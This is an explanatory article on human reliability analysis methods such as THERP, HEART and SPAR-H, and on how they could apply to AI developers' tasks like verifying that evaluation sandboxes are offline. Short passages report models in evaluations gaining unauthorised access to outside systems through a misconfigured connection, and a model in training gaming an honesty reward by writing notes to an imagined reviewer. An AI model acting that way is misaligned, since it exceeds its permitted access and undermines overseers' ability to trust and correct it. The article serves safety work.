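# Human reliability analysis and its relevance to AI developers

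## Human reliability analysis and the work of AI developers

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying, estimating and reducing human errors in defined tasks. It grew out of the engineering of hazardous plants in the 1960s. Engineers calculated the chance of an accident by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but these calculations would have missed much of the risk if they had left out the operators. HRA is still used mainly in nuclear power, though analysts have also used it in the offshore industry and in medicine.

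HRA methods were built for control rooms and cockpits, but staff at companies that build advanced AI systems mostly do research, and few of them resemble a reactor operator. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, left HRA out of the techniques they recommended, partly because such companies seemed to have no routine tasks in which a mistake could lead to catastrophe. Data are a further difficulty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) points out that reliability engineers usually have years or decades of records to work from, while AI developers have benchmarks. Still, somebody at these companies has to set up the AI systems, watch them and sometimes stop them, and that work looks more like running a plant.

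Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model does well on the data or tasks its developers give it. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer. Developers run many evaluations, and much of their training, inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the model from everything else. A monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that reviews what an AI system does and flags actions for people to check. In the release decision, a company's leaders choose whether to let outsiders use a model, and with what safeguards.

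Small errors in this work can have large effects. Anthropic's alignment assessment of four cybersecurity incidents (2026) describes evaluations in which models were told they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

### Identifying, estimating and reducing errors

Kirwan's textbook *A Guide to Practical Human Reliability Assessment* (1994) sets out three aims for HRA, in order: identify which errors can occur, estimate how likely they are, and, where the risk warrants it, make them less likely. Kirwan takes his definition of an error from Alan Swain, who developed one of the first HRA methods. Swain defined an error as an action, or a failure to act, that falls outside limits set by the system. Turning a dial two degrees too far is therefore an error only if the equipment cannot tolerate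 that deviation.

Under this definition, a human error need not be anyone's fault. Kirwan gives the example of a driver whose foot brake fails while the car is moving and who must stop with the handbrake or the gears. If the driver fails to stop, an analyst records a human error, although few people would hold the driver responsible. The harm depends on the car's speed and on who is nearby. Kirwan objects to blame on practical grounds, because a company that dismisses the operator and changes nothing else may well see the same accident again.

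The second aim requires a number, the human error probability:

*human error probability = number of errors ÷ number of opportunities for error*

If people using a vending machine buy tea by accident once in every 100 attempts to buy coffee, the probability of that error is 0.01. The probability depends on the number of attempts as well as the number of errors. Ten errors in a year give a probability of 0.01 if staff did the task 1,000 times, and 0.0001 if they did it 100,000 times. An incident log alone is therefore not enough to calculate the probability, because it doesn't record how often the task went right.

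In the 1960s analysts hoped to collect such figures for operators as engineers did for valves. They built several data banks, but all had fallen out of use by the time Kirwan was writing. Unlike a valve, which has a few fixed functions, a person interprets the situation, chooses among many possible actions and responds to dozens of conditions at once. Analysts turned instead to expert judgement, and to tables that mixed scarce data with experience. The consultancy Risktec (2022) still describes operating data as too scarce for direct counting in most cases, which is why analysts rely on published techniques such as THERP and HEART. Bell and Holroyd (2009) identified 72 candidate tools and acronyms in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, written for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. They examined 35 in detail and judged 17 potentially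 useful for major hazards.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Safety specialists sort human failures first by intention. In the wording that the oil and gas group HPOG reproduces from the HSE in *Managing Human Failures*, an error is an action or decision that the person did not intend, while a violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure. Errors then divide into slips, lapses and mistakes. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority gives everyday examples in *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*:

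- A **slip** is a simple, familiar action that goes wrong, such as moving a switch up instead of down.
- A **lapse** is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to indicate at a road junction.
- A **mistake** is doing the wrong thing in the belief that it is right, such as misjudging an overtaking manoeuvre in an unfamiliar, underpowered car.
- A **violation** is knowingly breaking a rule, such as driving above the speed limit.

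This classification is useful because the remedies differ. For slips and lapses, the HSA recommends checklists, standard layouts for controls, fewer interruptions and an independent check of critical steps. It doesn't list training here, which makes sense because the person already knows what to do. Its remedies for mistakes include training, emergency drills and diagnostic aids. For violations, it recommends explaining the reasons for a rule, supervising more closely and removing whatever tempts people to cut corners. Most violations come from a wish to get the job done, and some may be justified. The HSA's example of an exceptional violation is the airline captain who landed on the Hudson River.

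The categories are harder to apply than to recite. *Integrating patient safety education into early medical education* reports a quiz that students took before and after a course on patient safety. One question described a student who writes down a patient's drug allergies incorrectly. Only 24% of quiz-takers classified this as a slip before the course, and 61% did afterwards. The difficulty is understandable, because a wrong entry on a chart looks the same whether the writer was distracted or had misunderstood the patient.

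The same problem would arise at an AI developer. Suppose an engineer leaves a sandbox connected to the internet. The engineer may have selected the wrong setting (a slip), forgotten to close the connection after an earlier test (a lapse), believed that this evaluation needed it (a mistake), or skipped a compulsory check to save an hour (a violation). A checklist would help with the first two and do little about the last. Swain's classification can be applied without guessing at states of mind. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as a division between errors of omission, in which people fail to do something required, and errors of commission, in which they do something incorrect or unnecessary. An investigator can often tell from the records alone which type occurred, but the remedy still depends on why the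 person acted.

### Skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based work

*From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, explains that the psychologist James Reason based an influential model of error on Jens Rasmussen's earlier account of skilled work. Rasmussen worked at a Danish atomic energy laboratory, and had designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians find faults in electronic circuits. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), he distinguished three levels at which people control their actions.

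Riding a bicycle is skill-based. Once the rider has decided where to go, they make the movements without conscious attention and could not describe how they do it. Cooking from a recipe is rule-based, because the cook follows a learned or written procedure and can report what it is. Work becomes knowledge-based when no rule fits. If a sauce separates and the cook knows no way to rescue it, the cook has to think about why it separated, imagine what various remedies would do, and pick one. At this level, people set an explicit goal and test plans against a mental model of how the thing they are working on behaves.

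The boundaries between these levels move with practice and attention. A task that is knowledge-based for a beginner may be rule-based a month later and skill-based after a year. Slips and lapses happen mainly at the skill-based level. Mistakes are either rule-based, when people misapply a rule or apply a bad one, or knowledge-based, when they reason badly where they have no rule.

Moving up a level under pressure is difficult. Rasmussen illustrated this with congressional testimony from operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. One operator described interpreting a gauge through the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. Another recalled the crew trying to decide which of several procedures applied, and said the right one "has not been written, in fact." The crew were still looking for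 a rule when they needed to work out the physical state of the reactor.

AI developers work at all three levels. Typing a familiar command is skill-based, and following a fixed sequence of checks before a test is rule-based. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case that called for knowledge-based work. In February 2026, staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to gain a reward meant for honesty. Staff had to reason about what to do because no checklist covers the first appearance of such behaviour. The company discarded three days of training and changed the training environments, the sets of automatically scored tasks the model had been learning from.

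The proportions matter for HRA because, as Bell and Holroyd note, the earliest methods concentrate on the skill and rule levels, and several of these methods are still in regular use. Rasmussen was wary of going further. He thought reliability engineers had already made several premature attempts to quantify human performance because they needed predictions so badly.

### Routine tasks and safety-critical tasks

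People do a routine task repeatedly in much the same way, with a known correct result. An error in a safety-critical task could lead to serious harm unless something else catches it. These two properties are easy to confuse, but many tasks have only one of them, and an organisation that ignores the difference can waste a lot of effort. One common pitfall the HSE lists is detailing every task on a site and losing sight of where the effort would do the most good.

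| | Safety-critical | Not safety-critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine** | *Nuclear plant:* returning valves to their correct positions after a regular test of the emergency cooling system. *AI developer:* verifying before each cybersecurity evaluation that the sandbox has no internet connection. | *Nuclear plant:* logging deliveries of office supplies. *AI developer:* updating a weekly chart of computing costs. |
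| **Not routine** | *Nuclear plant:* diagnosing an accident that no written procedure covers. *AI developer:* deciding whether to discard several days of training after a model starts gaming its rewards. | *Nuclear plant:* planning an exhibition for the visitor centre. *AI developer:* investigating why a small research model writes bad rhymes. |

Both safety-critical examples from AI development are real. Anthropic has asked its outside testers to verify the configuration before every cybersecurity evaluation, and it does the same itself. Evaluators run these tests many thousands of times, so the errors and the opportunities for error could in principle be counted. This isn't possible for the decision to discard training, because it happened once, in circumstances that may not recur, and there was no agreed right answer to compare it with. A release decision is closer to this case, since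 a company makes few of them and each concerns a different model.

Other tasks don't fit neatly into one row. For example, when Anthropic's automated review flags a training environment as defective, a person has to decide whether the flag is right. This task is frequent enough to be routine, but it can require judgement.

A task can also move between the columns without changing. Anthropic found that before the 2026 incidents it had largely relied on one layer of defence in its evaluations, the configuration of the environment, so an error in that configuration could do serious harm by itself. The company has since deployed software that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. If that software works, a configuration error is less dangerous, and safety depends more on whoever answers the alert.

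### High-reliability organisations and personnel reliability programmes

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is easily confused with research on high-reliability organisations, which are bodies that do hazardous work for long periods with few serious accidents. The original cases were a nuclear power plant, an air traffic control organisation and a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier. Researchers in this field study how a whole organisation behaves, including how its teams communicate and respond to early signs of trouble. HRA analysts usually start with one task and try to estimate the probability of human error in it. Ideally the two approaches would be combined, since an organisation's habits affect how well its members do each task. But French and colleagues (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, concluded that no method had yet covered individual, team and organisational behaviour together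 in an overall assessment of risk.

Personnel reliability programmes assess whether a particular person can be trusted with access to weapons, pathogens or other dangerous material. *Personnel Reliability*, a page from ASPR, the US government's health preparedness agency, lists what such programmes may involve at laboratories handling the most dangerous pathogens: background investigations, medical and psychological assessments, drug tests, polygraph examinations and credit checks. Monitoring continues after hiring, with reports from colleagues and supervisors. These programmes are meant to guard against insiders who intend harm, whereas HRA analysts mostly assume that people are trying to do the job properly. Violations fall between these two cases because they are deliberate but rarely malicious.

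When few employees are threats, even a fairly accurate screening test can fail many loyal staff or miss most of the threats. *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (National Research Council, 2009), published after the FBI concluded that a long-serving army laboratory employee had carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, repeats an example of a polygraph test given to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. A setting sensitive enough to catch 8 of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal staff. A setting that cut the false alarms to about 40 would let 8 of the spies pass. Actual screening for access to dangerous pathogens had rejected 192 of 31,349 applications, or about 0.6%, and the council could not tell from this whether the process was too lax or employers had already weeded out unsuitable candidates.

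In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) propose extending personnel security to AI systems. They reason that an organisation that gives an AI system access to valuable things is trusting it much as it trusts an employee. Their proposal concerns whether the AI system is trustworthy, whereas HRA would apply to the people who configure its sandbox and respond to the monitor's alerts, who can forget a step even if they are entirely trustworthy.

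## How error probabilities are calculated

Direct counts of errors are scarce, so HRA analysts usually start from a published error rate for a similar task, adjust it for local conditions, and combine it with the rates for the other actions in the job. Much of the skill is in judging which tasks are similar and whether one error makes another more likely.

### THERP

Analysts using the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) divide a job into very small actions and build the error estimate from them. Alan Swain developed the method at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, before applying it to reactors. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a landmark estimate of accident risk at American nuclear plants, included analyses of human error. Swain (1978), in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, described the book that he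 and Henry Guttmann were writing to expand these analyses. They finished the book, Sandia's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, in 1983. It contains the method and its tables of error rates, and is also meant to help readers recognise equipment, procedures and plant policies that make errors more likely.

The companion volume, *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983), is easier to follow. It demonstrates each step using the example of a crew responding to a small leak of cooling water from a reactor.

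The analyst first visits the plant and asks an operator to talk through the job, until the analyst understands it well enough to do it. Reading the written procedure is a poor substitute, because people don't always follow it line by line. In this example, the operators said they knew the procedure for cooling down the reactor so well that they couldn't think of a situation in which they would look it up. Bell and Swain therefore treated the cooldown as a single task that an operator might forget to start, rather than as a list of steps that might each be skipped.

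Next, the analyst breaks the job into actions and lists the plausible errors for each, which depend largely on the layout of the room. Coloured tape surrounds a group of four valve switches, so an operator is unlikely to pick the wrong group. However, a similar switch sits right beside the fourth, and an operator could easily mistake it for part of the group. In the ventilation room, dozens of similar switches cover one wall with nothing to show where each group is, so the analyst lists a separate selection error for every switch there. The analyst lists no selection errors for some large valves outside the pump rooms, because nothing nearby looks like them.

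Bell and Swain listed 27 possible errors by the control room operators. The engineers who model the plant's equipment then decided that nine of these would defeat the response to the leak and sixteen would not. The analysts set the other two aside for separate study because of what had happened at Three Mile Island.

The analyst then looks up a base rate for each error in the handbook's tables. The rate for skipping a step in a long written procedure without checkboxes is 0.01. The rate for misreading a number is 0.001 on a digital display, 0.003 on an analogue meter and 0.006 on a chart recorder. Every rate has an error factor, which is 3 for most of this example. Dividing and multiplying the rate by this factor gives a range that should include about 90% of real cases, so the range for a rate of 0.01 is 0.003 to 0.03. These ranges are based on expert judgement and are not statistical confidence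 limits. Most of the rates are extrapolated from work outside nuclear plants that involves similar behaviour.

The analyst now adjusts for performance shaping factors, conditions such as time pressure or poor training that raise or lower the probability of error. The rates in the tables are for experienced staff in normal operation. A leak puts the crew under moderately high stress, which doubles the rate for simple step-by-step actions and multiplies it by five for tasks such as tracking a changing display. The analyst doubles the rates again for staff who must wear protective clothing outside the control room, because heat and discomfort push them to hurry.

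A second operator is also present and may notice the first one's errors. He spends most of his time on the telephone directing a colleague elsewhere in the plant, and Bell and Swain judged that he would catch about half. With that allowance, the nine errors look like this:

| Error | Base rate | Under stress | With second operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets to track pressure and temperature | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0102 |
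| Misreads pressure on the chart recorder | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.0155 |
| Misreads temperature on the digital display | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Misreads the pressure–temperature graph | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0263 |
| Forgets to start the cooldown | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0102 |
| Forgets to respond to the water tank's level | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0102 |
| Misreads the tank's level on the analogue meter | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.0076 |
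| Selects the wrong pair of valve switches | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Turns those switches the wrong way | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

To combine them, the analyst draws an event tree, a diagram that splits at each action into a success branch and an error branch. Any one of the nine errors makes the response fail, so only the path with no errors counts as success. Multiplying the nine success probabilities along that path (0.9898 × 0.98455 × 0.9975 and so on) gives a 0.918 probability of success, or an 8.2% chance of failure.

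Bell and Swain advise adding recovery to the tree last, since a sequence that already looks safe without it needs no further analysis. If the operators forget about the water tank, an alarm will sound when the water runs low. About nine other alarms would be sounding by then, and the handbook's rate for ignoring one alarm among ten is 0.05. Including this chance of recovery lowers the probability of failure to 7.3%.

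The analyst can then change one thing at a time and recalculate the total. Misreading the chart recorder and misreading the graph account for about half of the risk in the table. Replacing the chart recorder with a digital meter and redrawing the graph would reduce the probability of failure from 7.3% to 4.2%. This comparison is more robust than the percentages themselves, because even if every base rate were twice as high as it should be, improving the two displays would still be the best use of money.

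THERP is weaker when the crew has to work out what is wrong. Most of its tabulated error rates are for rule-based actions. For diagnosis, the handbook gives a curve showing how the probability that the crew has not yet identified the problem falls with time after the first clear signal. Analysts also rarely consider actions that no procedure calls for. They may record that an operator could pick the wrong switch, but they don't usually ask which switch or how using it would affect the plant.

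### Dependence

In the leak example, adding a second operator only lowers the chance that the step is forgotten from 2% to the 1.02% shown in the table. If each operator forgot the step 2% of the time for unrelated reasons, both would forget it 0.04% of the time. The table's figure is about 25 times higher entirely because the operators' errors are dependent.

THERP has five levels of dependence, each with its own formula. The table below gives them as they appear in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026). In the formulas, *p* is the probability that the second person would err if the first had no influence on them. The last column shows the share of the first person's errors that the second could catch even if *p* were zero.

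| Dependence | Probability that the second person errs after the first has | Most errors the second person could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 100% |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*) / 20 | 95% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*) / 7 | 86% |
| High | (1 + *p*) / 2 | 50% |
| Complete | 1 | 0% |

The three middle formulas are weighted averages. Under moderate dependence, when the first person errs, the second errs as a result one time in seven and works independently the other six. Even a very careful checker therefore has at least a one-in-seven chance of error. The same formulas apply when one person does two tasks in succession and an error on the first makes an error on the second more likely.

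Choosing the level of dependence takes judgement. Bell and Swain suggest first asking whether the two actions are unrelated or one causes the other. If neither is true, the analyst picks low dependence when the actions are close to unrelated, high dependence when one comes close to causing the other, and moderate dependence otherwise. Some later analysts instead use a checklist to check whether the two actions involve the same crew, at about the same time, in the same place, with no new information in between.

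Whaley, Boring and colleagues (2007), in *Lessons Learned from Dependency Usage in HERA*, warn against applying such a list mechanically. They trace dependence to what people know and expect. Two crews who never meet can make the same error months apart if both have learned to regard a faulty condition as normal, and a checker who shares the operator's assumptions is not independent even if they work in another building. But two errors by one crew in the same hour may be unrelated. Whaley and colleagues also distinguish dependence from a shared cause. If bad lighting makes two unrelated errors more likely, the analyst should raise both base rates and leave the dependence at zero.

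According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented basis for the weights of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 and recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from student operators starting up a simulated reactor. In eight example pairs of actions, the estimated weights ranged from 20% to 100%. But each estimate rests on only one or two students who failed both actions, and the estimate would have been zero for any pair that no student failed together. These data are too sparse to replace the old weights, but analysts would be unwise to treat the old weights as measurements.

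### HEART

A full THERP analysis takes a lot of work. Bell and Holroyd report that assessors may need one or two weeks of training. Swain wrote a shortened version in 1987, but by then Jerry Williams, at Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, had proposed a quicker method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART). Its users rate a task as a whole instead of adding up separate actions.

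The analyst first matches the task to one of nine generic types. Eight are listed here in shortened form, and the ninth is for tasks that fit none of them.

| Type of task | Base rate |
|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 |
| Changing the state of a system in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 |
| Complex, needing a high level of understanding and skill | 0.16 |
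| Fairly simple, done rapidly or with little attention | 0.09 |
| Routine, highly practised and rapid, needing little skill | 0.02 |
| Changing the state of a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 |
| Completely familiar, well designed and highly practised, done several times an hour | 0.0004 |
| Responding to a system's command with the help of automated supervision | 0.00002 |

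The analyst then looks through a list of 38 error-producing conditions and picks those that apply. Each has a multiplier, the most by which it could raise the error rate. Unfamiliarity with the situation has a multiplier of 17, and shortage of time has 11. Because a condition is rarely present at full strength, the analyst also judges what share of the effect applies, from 0 to 1. Gibson and Kirwan, in *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases*, print the formula, which in plain words is:

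*human error probability = base rate × [(multiplier₁ − 1) × share₁ + 1] × [(multiplier₂ − 1) × share₂ + 1] × …*

The formula has one bracket for each condition. The bracket equals 1 when the share is 0, so the condition changes nothing, and it equals the full multiplier when the share is 1. If the calculated probability is above 1, the analyst records it as 1.

Bell and Holroyd give an example with a base rate of 0.003. The operator is somewhat inexperienced (a multiplier of 3 at a share of 0.4), must use a technique opposite to the usual one (6 at a share of 1), and underestimates the danger (4 at a share of 0.8). The adjusted multipliers are 1.8, 6 and 3.4. Multiplying the base rate by all three gives an error probability of 0.11, or about one error in nine attempts, compared with one in 333 at the base rate.

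The first step, choosing the type of task, matters even more. The rate for an unfamiliar task done at speed is almost 1,400 times the rate for a highly practised one, which is far more than any single condition could add. Some of the task descriptions also overlap, so a clerk's task of following a written procedure in a rush could be assigned a rate of 0.003 or 0.09. Bell and Holroyd warn that two assessors may reach very different answers for the same task, and that they can easily count a condition twice, once in the type of task and again as a multiplier.

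Williams chose the multipliers in the 1980s, when the research was much harder to search. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) reviewed some 25,000 papers and abstracts and found 180 that met their standards. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions, revised six, and proposed two new ones, distraction and time of day. Distraction can multiply errors by up to 4, and time of day by 2.4. People are most reliable at about four in the afternoon and least reliable at about three in the morning.

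This is only partly reassuring, because Bell and Williams kept a multiplier not just when new evidence supported it but also when they found nothing to challenge it. Some of their revisions rest on little evidence. For example, their multiplier for having an unnecessary extra person present draws on two older studies and a newer one, which found that candidates were more likely to fail a driving test when another candidate was in the car. Bell and Williams also raised the multiplier for severe emotional stress from 1.3 to 2, while a THERP analyst may multiply by 5 for stress that is only moderately high. Part of the gap arises because HEART treats shortage of time as a separate condition, but the two methods can still produce quite different numbers for the same situation.

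Other industries have kept the formula and replaced the tables. In the version for air traffic control that Gibson and Kirwan describe, the chance of failing to respond is 0.0004 for a unique, trusted alarm that is both visible and audible, and 0.13 for a visual change on a display, such as an aircraft's label dimming. This 325-fold difference can help designers of a control tower choose how to alert controllers, and in one trial the analysis pointed to the value of a dedicated alarm. Gibson and Kirwan took their rates from studies and simulations of controllers where they could, and marked several others as placeholders until better data arrived.

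### An example: checking that a sandbox is offline

AI developers could do the same for their own tasks, but until they do, an analyst would have to borrow numbers from existing methods. Suppose someone confirms before each model test that the sandbox has no internet connection. The numbers below come from HEART and THERP and are illustrations, not measurements of AI staff.

The closest type of task is following a procedure with some checking, at 0.003. Suppose also that the team is mildly short of time, so that the multiplier of 11 applies at a share of 0.2:

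*0.003 × [(11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1] = 0.003 × 3 = 0.009*

If every sandbox had a bad connection, the checker would miss it in nine tests out of 1,000. Over 500 tests, the expected number of misses is 4.5, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.009)⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%.

The obvious remedy is to add a second checker. HEART has no model of dependence between the two people's errors, so this part of the calculation uses THERP's formulas, with the same basic error rate for both people.

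| Second checker | Probability that the check fails in one test | Probability of at least one failed check in 500 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.009 | 99% |
| Fully independent | 0.00008 | 4% |
| Low dependence | 0.0005 | 23% |
| Moderate dependence | 0.0014 | 49% |
| High dependence | 0.0045 | 90% |

With moderate dependence, the second checker's chance of missing what the first has missed is (1 + 6 × 0.009) / 7, or about 0.15, more than sixteen times their error rate when working alone. A colleague who glances at the first person's ticked box could easily be this dependent, or more so. One who tests the connection without seeing the first result would be closer to the top of the table.

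Asking the second person to be more careful achieves very little. If they halved their own error rate but stayed moderately dependent, the 49% would fall only to 48%. Giving both people enough time would bring it down to about 20%. Automating most of the job might lower it further. If software tested the connection and a person only had to obey its instruction to stop, the last row of the HEART table might apply, and the chance of an error in 500 tests would be 1%, assuming the software works.

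A failed check can lead to an escape only if the sandbox was also connected. If engineers left the connection open in one test out of 100, for reasons unrelated to the check, the probability that a single checker would let at least one connected test through in 500 would be about 4%. The one-in-100 figure is invented, and the probability would be higher if the two errors were related, as they may be when the same hurried engineer configures and checks the sandbox.

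The number of tests can also be misleading. If all 500 tests copy one configuration and someone checks it once, there has been one opportunity for error, not 500. A miss is then much less likely than with 500 separate checks, but it affects every test. An analyst can't tell from the number of tests whether they share a configuration, and would need to ask the staff how they set them up.

### SPAR-H, ATHEANA and IDHEAS

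The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted a faster method than THERP for its routine work, so it developed the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Human Reliability Analysis method (SPAR-H) from a 1994 model. As Bell and Holroyd explain, analysts using SPAR-H start from two error rates, 0.01 for diagnosing a situation and 0.001 for carrying out an action. They then multiply these rates by factors for up to eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, training and experience, procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty and work processes. These factors can raise the estimate or, when conditions are good, lower it. SPAR-H uses THERP's formulas for dependence.

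Multiplying can produce impossible answers. If the conditions together raised a diagnosis rate of 0.01 by a factor of 200, the probability of error would be 2. SPAR-H therefore has a correction, in which *r* is the base rate and *C* is the product of the factors:

*human error probability = rC / [r(C − 1) + 1]*

In this case the corrected answer is 0.67. SPAR-H is quick and easy to retrace, but its eight conditions may be too coarse for a detailed study, and it gives no guidance on finding the errors. The methods also start from different numbers, so an AI developer could change its estimate tenfold by choosing another method. For the sandbox check, SPAR-H would start at 0.001 and HEART at 0.003. THERP would start at 0.01 if the check were one step in a long procedure with no boxes to tick.

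Critics of the early methods raised the deeper objection that people often do something harmful because the situation makes it look right, and a table of base rates doesn't identify such situations. From the 1990s, researchers developed a second generation of methods to account for context and errors of commission. One of these, A Technique for Human Error Analysis (ATHEANA), also came from the NRC.

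ATHEANA analysts start from an unsafe action and search for circumstances in which a competent crew would probably take it, which they call an error-forcing context. At Three Mile Island, operators cut back the emergency cooling because an instrument reading made them think the reactor system had too much water. A THERP analyst might ask how often operators forget to leave the cooling on, while an ATHEANA analyst would ask which faults could make turning it down seem sensible, and how likely those faults are. To calculate the probability of the error, ATHEANA analysts multiply the probability of each context they have found by the probability of the unsafe action in that context, then add the results.

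The same search could change the sandbox estimate. One test in 50 might need an approved link to an internal server, which would trigger the connection warning even when nothing is wrong. If staff learn to dismiss the warning and fail to look further in half of these tests, this situation alone adds 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01, to the error probability, which is more than the entire earlier estimate. These numbers are also invented, but an analyst who only looked up a base rate would not have considered the internal server.

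Finding such situations takes time and imagination. Bell and Holroyd judged in 2009 that ATHEANA needed a lot of resources and further development. They added that the second-generation methods had not yet been empirically validated, and that only MERMOS, a method from the French electricity company EDF, seemed to be in regular use. Several older methods have done reasonably well in validation tests.

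By then the NRC had too many methods to choose from. In 2006 its commissioners ordered an evaluation of the competing models, to be followed by a proposal for either a single model or guidance on when to use each. According to a presentation by the NRC (2021), the staff chose a single model, which they called the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS). *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) set out the general framework fifteen years after the commissioners' order. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes the version for calculating probabilities, which the NRC first developed in 2019.

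IDHEAS analysts divide a task by the kind of thinking it requires: detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, carrying out the action, and coordinating with other teams. They estimate how each could fail under the given conditions. They separately calculate the chance that the crew does everything right but runs out of time. To assess dependence, they work out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action. This is closer to Whaley and colleagues' account of dependence than to choosing among five fixed levels.

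The method is in use but unfinished. *Base Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Human Failure Event Application* (Hunter, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes how NRC staff applied it to the human errors in the agency's own models of nuclear plants. That work revealed gaps in the guidance on errors of thinking, and the NRC began writing a desktop guide to fill them. In 2024 its staff were still developing, or planning, guidance on uncertain timing, recovery from errors and the uncertainty of the final probabilities. In July 2026, Yang and Park wrote that the field still relied on the older THERP equations for dependence.

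## Why the methods suit routine tasks, and when they would suit AI staff

THERP, HEART and SPAR-H all treat one performance of a task as an example of many similar performances. An analyst who gives a sandbox check a base rate of 0.003 assumes that people have done comparable work often enough for somebody to learn how it goes wrong. Swain and Guttmann stated this assumption in a 1980 draft of the THERP handbook, which the NRC published for comment. They wrote that operators differ from one another and from one moment to the next, but that analysts can still predict, within wide bounds, how reliably someone will do a task for which they have adequate training. They concentrated on calibration, maintenance and selected control-room tasks. They had not studied other work, including plant evacuation, emergency communications and the use of computer systems.

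### What repetition supplies

Repetition supplies the count of opportunities in an error probability, and it also determines how much a clean record is worth. If the true probability of error is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* attempts without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest error probability at which a clean record would still turn up by luck one time in 20:

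*highest plausible error probability = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

| Attempts in a row without an error | Highest plausible error probability |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Four good release decisions in a row are very little evidence that a company makes them reliably, because a company that got such decisions wrong half the time would still get four in a row right about once in 16 tries.

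A large number of checks can also make checkers look more reliable than they are, because a checker can miss a fault only when there is one. If engineers leave one sandbox in 100 connected to the internet, 500 checks will include about five open connections. A checker who caught all five could still have a 45% chance of missing the next one. The company would get a better estimate of the miss rate by planting open connections in sandboxes that contain no model and counting how many the checkers catch.

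Counting errors also requires someone to recognise them, which is easy when the task has a known correct result, such as a closed valve. Where reviewers have to use judgement, their own mistakes can outnumber the errors they are trying to count. Suppose, for illustration, that staff get a task wrong 1% of the time, and that reviewers misjudge 5% of correct work and 5% of incorrect work. The reviewers will report an error rate of 5.9%, and about five in six of the errors they report will be correct work.

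Past error rates predict future ones only while conditions stay stable. The NRC's guidance on good practice in HRA covers the work that plant staff do before any accident, such as calibrating sensors or restoring valves after maintenance. It describes this work as familiar, frequent and free of stress. The procedure and surroundings rarely change at random, and time pressure is seldom a strong influence. Staff also get several chances to correct an error, through a post-maintenance test, an independent check or a daily inspection. The NRC expects error probabilities between 0.01 and 0.0001 for these tasks, and treats much lower figures as suspect unless the analyst can justify them.

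Finally, repetition lets an organisation find out whether a remedy works, provided that errors come to light quickly, but this can take many attempts. An investigator using a conventional statistical test needs about 200 attempts before the change and 200 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 10%. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 4,700 before and 4,700 after, which would take a team running 500 tests a year almost 19 years. So even a routine task can be too rare, or too reliable, for analysts to measure small improvements directly, and they use rates from similar work instead.

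Research judgements lack most of these advantages. A researcher may have to decide whether a strange result is a bug in the test or a sign that the model is hiding something. There is no known right answer to check the decision against, and its consequences may take months to appear. By then the company may have moved on to a different model. Release decisions are rarer still, and luck affects how they turn out, so a single outcome is weak evidence of how good the decision was.

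HRA can still apply to some of the steps around a release. Somebody has to confirm that staff ran the required tests on the version the company is about to ship, and that the safeguards it promised are switched on. These checks have right answers, even if the decision to release doesn't. Analysts apply HRA to individual tasks, so it may suit a few parts of a job that is mostly judgement.

### Responses to rare accidents

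Nuclear analysts have always applied HRA to rare tasks as well as routine ones such as valve operation and calibration, which counts against the argument that it needs repetition. Few operators will ever face a serious reactor accident, yet Bell and Swain's main example was a crew responding to a leak of cooling water.

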